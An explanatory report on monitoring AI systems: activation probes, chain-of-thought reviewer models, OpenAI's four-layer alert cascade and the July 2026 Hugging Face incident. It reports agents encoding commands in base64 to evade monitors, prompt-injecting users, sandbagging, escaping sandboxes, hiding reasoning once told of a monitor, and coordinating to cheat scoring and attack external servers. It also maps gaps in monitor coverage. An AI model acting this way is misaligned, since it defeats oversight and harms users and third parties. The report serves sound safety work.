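Here z̄ₜ is the probe's average z over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weight is concentrated. The paper sets τ = 1. If there were only two positions, scoring −3 and 4, the one scoring 4 would then receive 99.9% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one stray token from triggering a refusal. In live use, the system uses a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

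The probe takes little computation even when it uses every layer. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score weights the probe's z at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do.

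The cost formula explains most of the saving. Anthropic's previous cascade screened all traffic with a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the larger one, and passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it for screening. The probe needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055, or one-eighth of the previous figure. This is in line with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The table shows Anthropic's results for four successive systems, with compute relative to the oldest.

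| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the probe cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed real traffic without its decisions reaching users. Of every million requests, the cascade sent about 55,000 to the larger classifier and would have refused 500, or 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that an earlier version of the classifiers refused. Their table also shows that the two systems immediately before the cascade refused slightly less than it would have. These rates come from different periods, though, so a difference of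 about 0.01 percentage points may not mean much.

A refusal rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because some of those 500 refusals may have been correct and the shadow deployment can't show how many harmful exchanges the system let through.

The two companies give opposite advice on whether to store activations for training. Kramár and colleagues store activations from their single layer on disk so that they can try new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues use activations from every layer and recompute them during training, because moving that much data in and out of storage takes longer than running the model again.

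### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

A probe can read a different model from the one that serves the user. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Goodfire, a developer of interpretability tools, describes probes that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to filter out this information before processing the messages further. Goodfire attached the probes to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the main one. This works even when a company has no access to the main model's internals, but running the extra model takes additional compute.

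The developers couldn't train on customers' real personal data, so they trained the probes on invented messages and tested them on real ones. They compared probes that read raw activations with probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both kinds of probe classified each token separately and processed text in sections of up to 128 tokens, a length that limits the problems long texts cause.

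Rakuten deployed the sparse-autoencoder probes, which lost much less accuracy than the probes reading raw activations when moved from invented to real messages. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had mostly found no advantage in using sparse-autoencoder features for classification. Goodfire suggests that the cause may be the unusually large difference between training and real data, or the large amount of Japanese text. On English text alone, the sparse-autoencoder probes did no better than the raw-activation probes.

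The vendor reports that the probes were about as accurate as prompting GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 to do the same job, and cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much. The probes achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96%. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data scored only 51%, so the model's activations contained information that prompting did not bring out.

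These comparisons leave out the strongest competitor, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, which is a text classifier considerably smaller than Llama. Goodfire found that it matched the best probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes in this situation because they are more flexible. A company that already runs the extra model can add another probe with almost no extra compute and without affecting the existing ones, whereas extending a fine-tuned classifier means retraining it or running a second one.

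### What a probe can't detect

A probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect, so Anthropic's weapons probe gives no warning when an agent switches off a security alert. To cover a new danger, developers need new labelled examples. These are easier to write for misuse, where experts can describe harmful requests in advance, than for misalignment that nobody has yet seen.

The systems at Google, Anthropic and Rakuten all look for misuse or personal data. Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception by the model itself. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on one model, in which a probe separated deceptive answers from ordinary ones almost perfectly. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the ordinary answers, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive answers in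 one dataset.

A probe may also respond to something that often accompanies the property. One linear probe in the Gemini study missed only 5% of the conversations that became harmful over several turns, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security, possibly because it was responding largely to the subject. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Hard negatives can expose this problem if the developer thinks of the right ones. Goodfire argues that sparse-autoencoder features help too, because an analyst can inspect which features a probe relies on, but it hasn't published results from such inspections.

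People who deliberately disguise their requests can still get past all of the misuse monitors described here some of the time.

### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When the developer updates that model, the same text produces different activations, and the probe may stop working without any visible fault. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this by training probes on two small open-weight models, updating the models, and running the old probes on the new versions. It measured the change in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

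Fine-tuning degraded probes far more often than quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources. Quantisation reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

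In most cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the property, and the old weights no longer matched it. Duan repaired probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a conversion from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But the standard for success was fairly lenient. As Shire and Kim point out, a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

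Shire and Kim show that a probe can pass an AUC test after a model update and still flag a very different share of harmless prompts. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags every harmless prompt that used to score less than 1 below the threshold. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as degraded under Duan's criteria.

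Large developers can avoid some of this risk by training new probes for every release. Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe that reads that model's own activations. The risk is greater for a company that builds a probe on someone else's model and receives updates it didn't schedule.

The false positive rate is easy to restore after a model update. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from their scores, which brought the average rate to within about 4% of its target. Converting the new activations to match the old ones did not remove the need for a new threshold. With one common way of fitting the conversion, the AUC held up but the false positive rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. To measure how much harmful traffic the probe now catches, the developer also has to run labelled harmful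 examples through the updated model.

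## How much can a monitor learn from a model's written reasoning and actions?

A reviewer model is a language model that a developer instructs to read and judge another model's transcript. Unlike a probe, it can compare what an agent did with what the user asked for and explain its verdict. However, it can only use what the transcript contains. Reviewers catch more when they can read the chain of thought as well as the actions, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model reveals less in its chain of thought than earlier ones did.

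### How a reviewer model works

The developer writes instructions describing the behaviour to look for, attaches the transcript and asks a reviewer model for a verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the reviewing system for Astra, which was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The system checks the conversation, the chain of thought and the agent's actions for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without authorisation. By October 2026, OpenAI was using reviewer models as the second of four layers, after probes.

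OpenAI's monitor sorts misaligned behaviour in coding sessions into 11 categories, including deception and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behaviour is minor, such as claiming more success than the agent achieved. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, the only level 4 ratings have been false alarms or have come from artificial tests.

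One level 3 case shows why the reviewer needs the whole conversation. In a simulated session, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. Reading settings and messages is ordinary debugging, but the user had not given Astra permission to take the token.

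The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance. It can pause or end a session when it detects something serious, though the agent may already have done harm by then. IT Brief Australia notes that faster review could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. If each review took five seconds, checking 200 tool calls one by one first would add almost 17 minutes to a session.

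The system's capabilities also depend on how customers connect to the model. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can review each one and send an alert but can't group them into a session or pause that session. It could therefore miss a harmful sequence of actions, as OpenAI's earlier controls did.

To check a reviewer, people label a sample of sessions and compare their labels with its verdicts. This works well for flagged sessions but poorly for missed ones. If one session in 10,000 contains a serious problem and the reviewer misses half of those sessions, people would have to read about 20,000 unflagged sessions, on average, to find one that it missed. Developers therefore also use tests in which they can establish independently whether the model misbehaved.

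Those labels can be wrong too. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors often flagged a model that had tried to sabotage something and failed. The labels counted these sessions as harmless, so correct flags looked like false alarms. OpenAI's staff found a similar problem when they read disagreements in a test of whether Astra asks for confirmation. Most of the apparent misses came from faults in the test, such as a monitor and a grader disagreeing about which file operation needed the user's consent.

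### Five months of OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, reviewed everything the agents saw and did, including their chains of thought. Staff reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

The system had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or one in tens of thousands of sessions, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

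The agents disguised commands in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance, to get around monitors. They called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some wrote prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack a model, and aimed them at the user. In one of these cases, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, though some readers thought the agent was trying to stop the questions.

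OpenAI concluded that its models were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, especially when a user's request unintentionally encouraged this. The company had seen no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation, and had detected no real sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

The system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. It could still amount to thousands of sessions, and unusual setups may behave differently from the others.

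The evidence on missed cases is weaker. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. But employees report only what they notice, and an agent hiding something from a monitor would probably hide it from them too. One OpenAI researcher argued at the time that monitors should catch an agent planning to evade them, because the models seemed unable to control their chains of thought, but Astra has since weakened that argument.

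The reviewer also came from the same developer as the agents, and was sometimes the same model, so it could share their blind spots or, in the worst case, cover for them. OpenAI's researchers accept that they have to watch for this. They run several monitors on each session, including older models, but still rely mainly on the most powerful ones.

### Why reasoning reveals more than actions

A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down intermediate results and read them back, so it tends to write out some of its work on hard problems. This written reasoning can also include the model's reasons for acting, which its actions often don't show. A wrong answer on a test could be an honest mistake, but in one example from Guan and colleagues, the model's reasoning ends with a decision to pick option C because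 it is wrong.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that reading a model's chain of thought helps catch reward hacking during training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* announced 13 evaluations of monitorability, meaning how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues divide these evaluations into three types.

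| Type | How researchers establish the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt and measure how the answers shift | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question |
| Process | They use problems with few possible routes to the answer | A physics problem that requires particular theorems |
| Outcome property | They check the result directly | An impossible coding task, where passing the tests proves that the model cheated |

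The researchers score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They avoid accuracy because it depends on how often a model misbehaves. If a model cheats in 1% of sessions, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Intervention tests need a further adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model chooses option D by chance 25% of the time. The researchers then add a hint that the answer is D. The model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it chooses D in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%, from which they calculate the minimum share of D answers that the hint must have caused:

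(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

A monitor that attributes at least 71% of those answers to the hint gets the maximum recall score. In this example the hint caused 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of them, so the monitor could miss almost a quarter of the influenced answers and still get that score. The test is strictest when the model would rarely have given the hinted answer without the hint.

Random variation can also distort the scores. The researchers try to discard questions on which the change had no effect, but about half of those appear to show a positive effect by luck and are kept. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected for this by using 60% of the runs to choose questions and the rest to score them. The correction removed an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. Further checks suggested that the model had stopped sandbagging,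 which left little for a monitor to find.

In the original experiments, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only tool calls and final answers. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and monitors were generally unreliable when chains were short or missing. A developer can therefore get similar ability and easier monitoring from a smaller model that reasons for longer, though it costs more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions about its work also helped in many of the tests.

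A chain of thought can be useful without describing everything a model computes. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader can still follow the work. The serious gaps are in misbehaviour that requires no reasoning. In one set of tests by Guan and colleagues, models were supposed to admit that broken tools or missing information had prevented them from finishing a task. Some lied, and their reasoning gave no sign of it. These were the only genuine misses the researchers found among their tests for harmful outcomes.

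To find failures that no test covers, researchers need other signals, such as how users react.

### How training can hide misbehaviour

A developer might want to penalise a model during training whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving without writing about it. Both get the same reward if the monitor can't tell them apart, so training can teach a model to hide its intent. Guan and colleagues deliberately tried to make models less monitorable by rewarding them for what their chains of thought contained, and their evaluations detected the decrease.

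OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong, direct training pressure on chains of thought. It also publishes monitorability results with its new reasoning models while it relies on this kind of monitoring. Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. For instance, rewarding short answers may also shorten the reasoning. Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally exposed chains of thought to training pressure.

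Other researchers are trying to train models to reveal in their chain of thought what influenced their answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) develops three methods for this. However, a model trained this way could learn to mention only the influences that researchers test for.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when nobody asks Astra to hide anything. In OpenAI's evaluations of both models, monitors did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, whether they read only the chain of thought or everything.

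Most of the drop comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons for longer, but it remains in some tests. For example, after a patient's opinion changes Astra's diagnosis, the reasoning may give medical grounds that seem independent of that opinion. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tends to describe its cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly writes that it is bypassing the rule.

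Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test Astra was easier to catch because it hid data badly. Both models smuggled the same confidential figures out of a company. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments on a web page, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their reasoning when told, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

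In the next set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and checked whether monitors detected it. In most of these tests, OpenAI also asked Astra to avoid detection. The monitors did not see the instructions to misbehave.

| What Astra did | Monitor reading only the chain of thought | Monitor reading reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a honeypot, a decoy system planted as a trap | Caught every attack until Astra learned of the monitor, then substantially fewer | Caught every attack |
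| Sabotaged copies of OpenAI's services | Missed Astra more often than Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
| Escaped from a sandbox | Missed some escapes, mainly when Astra reasoned little | Missed none |
| Sandbagged on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% | Production monitor's first layer caught almost none |
| Sandbagged on coding tasks | Caught none | Production monitor's first layer caught 2.1% |
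| Solved an unrelated maths problem in secret | Caught it | Caught it every time |

The honeypot result is the most worrying for everyday monitoring, because Astra changed its behaviour without being asked to hide anything. After OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less there, and some successful attacks contained no reasoning at all. Astra attacked only because OpenAI told it to, so the test doesn't show that it would start such an attack by itself.

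The monitors that read actions did well on sabotage largely because the sabotage was visible. But the specialised monitor missed one case in which Astra redirected a model's traffic to an unmonitored server and presented this as a narrow test within its benchmark work. OpenAI's production system also sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

Sandbagging is harder to detect, since a deliberate failure can look like a real one. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on the questions about dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor reading Sol's reasoning caught nearly all of this sandbagging, even when Sol was trying to hide it. But the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of it from either model, even when they weren't trying to hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging,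 so the absence of sandbagging from its March report is weak evidence that none occurred.

The maths test gave the most reassuring result. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra at least 1,000 tokens of work and asked it to hide the answer in unrelated code. Astra solved some of them but was detected every time it did. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that the danger may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

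Critics object that this limit is too generous, because a model could use its chain of thought for the ordinary parts of a harmful task, such as working out how a program functions, and leave only the purpose unwritten. The maths test doesn't cover this possibility. Its monitor checked for irrelevant maths, which stands out in a coding session, while reasoning that serves sabotage may look like normal work on the task.

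### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the difficulty of the competition maths problems that each model could solve half the time without a chain of thought. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed, with more unclear phrases. It did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

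OpenAI found that the model's control over its chain of thought rose together with this ability to work without one. OpenAI is still investigating, but it is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct training pressure to the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase in control. OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki has pointed out that modern models mix reasoning with messages to people and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which could put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

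Critics doubt that greater ability explains the whole change, because the fall was larger than earlier trends suggested. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did not materially reduce monitorability. But in Astra, control over the chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. Critics suggest that accidental training pressure, or training data that describes how companies monitor their models, may have contributed.

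They also point to recurrent depth, a technique that Astra uses, according to press reports. The technique passes the same text through some of the model's layers several times, so the model does more computation before it writes anything. Pachocki says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests the technique has had a limited effect so far, but developers could use more passes in later models. Researchers have begun testing this kind of model directly, for example in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

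The cause matters because a developer could undo a training mistake but would find it much harder to give up general ability. Control over reasoning is an imperfect warning sign by itself. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and on the evaluation.

### Whether to trust the monitors now

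OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The company now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, and says it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

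Critics reply that OpenAI is relying on chain-of-thought monitoring to show that a model is safe when that model has made the monitoring less reliable. A model that reveals less in its reasoning will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. But for this to explain the whole difference in flag counts, the monitor's recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for Sol, since 34 is 47% of 73. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, which monitors can catch without seeing any reasoning. It is more plausible for deception or deliberate underperformance.

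OpenAI warns that if future models decline as much as Astra did, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It says it will not accept further losses beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say where the limit is. Critics think its confidence should already be lower. Some of them investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. They say hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined their work.

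## How does a flag become a human decision, and how well has this worked?

Serious problems are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, so developers filter alerts through several stages before alerting a person. OpenAI's filtering led to a quick human response when a model escaped in September 2026. Weeks before the worst incident known so far, staff received a warning and let the agents continue.

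### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions a day, and 100 of them contain a serious problem. Its monitor flags 90% of the serious sessions (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Each day it produces 100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts and 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

The company then adds a second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In the table, precision is the share of alerts that are real problems, and reading time is calculated at ten minutes per alert.

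| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| Both monitors | 81 | 100 | 45% | 30 hours |

Reviewing alerts from the first monitor alone would keep more than 200 people busy all day, while four people could handle the alerts if the company used both monitors together. But with both, the company misses 19 of the 100 serious sessions, nine more than with the first monitor alone.

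This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, so the second is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless session because the first did. Real monitors may misjudge the same sessions, such as a security engineer's authorised break-in test. If the second monitor wrongly flags 20% of the first one's false alarms, staff receive 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 100. Recall could be higher than calculated, however, because the serious sessions that the first monitor flags may be the obvious ones, in which case the second will catch more than 90% of them.

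Precision also falls as models become safer. If only ten of the 10 million sessions are serious, the same two monitors produce about eight true alerts and 100 false ones.

### Setting a threshold for an unfinished session

An agent can work for hours, so a monitor that runs only at the end may be too late to stop anything. But repeated checks cause more false alarms, as they do for a probe that scores every token. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session with 200 independent checks has an 18% chance of at least one.

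Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, solve this by choosing the threshold for the whole session. A scoring model rates how safe the session looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold, λ. A harmless session therefore causes a false alarm if its lowest score is below λ. To choose λ, the developer collects sessions that people have labelled harmless, records the lowest score in each, and picks the highest threshold that flags an acceptable number of them.

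The paper gives two ways to decide what is acceptable. The more lenient one keeps the false alarm rate at or below a target ε on average, across all the sets of labelled sessions that the developer might have happened to collect. If the threshold flags k of n harmless sessions, the rule is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 counts the next, unseen session as a false alarm. With 999 harmless sessions and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold may flag up to nine of them. An unlucky set of sessions can still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate in live use exceeds the target.

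The stricter method limits that risk by letting the developer choose a confidence level, such as 95%. The false alarm rate then stays within the target for at least 95% of the sets of sessions that the developer might have collected. With the same 999 sessions, the developer would have to set the threshold so that it flagged only three. Because the monitor flags fewer sessions, it misses more problems. Developers can also use either method to limit missed problems instead of false alarms, but then they need labelled examples of unsafe sessions, which are much harder to collect.

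Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on solutions to maths problems, to catch wrong answers, and on conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful content. The monitors kept false alarms within the targets and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method, which models how scores are distributed at each step, caught more wrong solutions but much later.

The quality of the scores made a big difference. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset when they used a scoring model trained to recognise harm token by token, but less than 80% in another when they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The researchers also tried using the generating model's own confidence in each word as the score, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, this caught about half of the wrong maths solutions,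 while the dedicated scoring model caught more than 90%.

The target false alarm rates in that comparison, 5% to 50%, are far too high for a large service. At 10 million sessions a day, even 5% would mean 500,000 false alerts. The guarantee also holds only while live sessions resemble the labelled ones. A new model or a new group of customers could break it. Longer sessions could too, because a long harmless session has more chances to fall below the threshold.

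### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI greatly expanded its internal monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and described the expanded system on 29 October 2026. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* give detailed accounts. The system is a four-layer cascade.

Layer 0 consists of probes, with thresholds set to catch as much as possible. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. This sample helps measure what the probes miss but offers little protection, because a serious session they miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the next layer.

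Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1: reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, and staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Layer 1 is a reviewer model that gets the same context the agent had when it acted. For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. A long turn can therefore leave a long gap between reviews, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

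If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. It can read the flagged agent's full history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to test its conclusions. OpenAI uses two versions of this agent. The security investigator looks for events that need a response, such as a sandbox escape, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

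Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. For example, an agent might write that it only tested a connection when the network log shows it sent a large file. For work that skips this layer, the investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

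The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt AI agents as investigators. OpenAI invited a small team working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team found AI agents unreliable at this work, though people could not have read so much material in the available time. The team members noticed no lies from Sol, but they were not confident that they would have detected them.

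METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He said the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it. An explanation that convinces the reviewer may therefore convince the investigator too. The alert arithmetic above leaves out this kind of shared mistake. The system logs in layer 3 are useful partly because an agent's explanations don't change them.

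METR also studied an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comparison of the three companies' systems in Diario TI (2026) reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. Reading the reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the reasoning probably made the actions look justified. Running one reviewer with the chain of thought and another without it might catch both the cases where the reasoning helps and those where it misleads, but it would also produce more alerts.

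OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI acknowledges optimising the monitors' instructions for Sol. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many serious sessions its four layers miss.

### Who gets an alert, and when

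When OpenAI has paging switched on, the most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the problem. Some critical alerts automatically pause the work while the responders investigate.

Because of false alarms, OpenAI doesn't keep paging on at all hours for everything it monitors.

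| Internal traffic | First check | Comparison with system logs | Paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Reviewer model | Yes | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Probes | Yes | Working hours |
| Staff use of Codex | Reviewer model | Yes | Off |
| Less sensitive work | Probes | No | Working hours |

A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in a week. If staff leave at 5 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert sent at 6 p.m. that Friday waits 63 hours. A reviewer model checks the traffic from staff use of Codex, but the system doesn't page anyone at any hour.

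OpenAI is working on a rule that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The system could then stop an agent at night without waking anyone, but a false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt harmless work.

The amount of monitoring also depends on the model. OpenAI monitors every evaluation, reinforcement learning run and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, and in most other settings.

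Another version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with models that exceed OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold. When it flags a case, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It covers tool use through OpenAI's Responses API for developers, but not through its Chat Completions API. OpenAI also honours agreements not to store some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

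For external use, the customer usually decides how to respond to a flag. This suits misalignment, since a customer whose agent is misbehaving has good reason to stop it. It wouldn't work for misuse, where the customer may be the one causing the harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. But about 1,200 of them communicated through Artifactory, an internal store for software packages, as Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their original aim was to cheat the test's automatic scoring system.

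OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations. In its technical report, OpenAI says it disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off safeguards that block an agent's actions, since blocking lowers the score, but a poor reason to turn off a monitor that only watches. OpenAI also claims that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had tools that could have detected the problem but wasn't using them on these evaluations.

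Staff had several other chances to notice:

- In May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents accessing the internet without permission.
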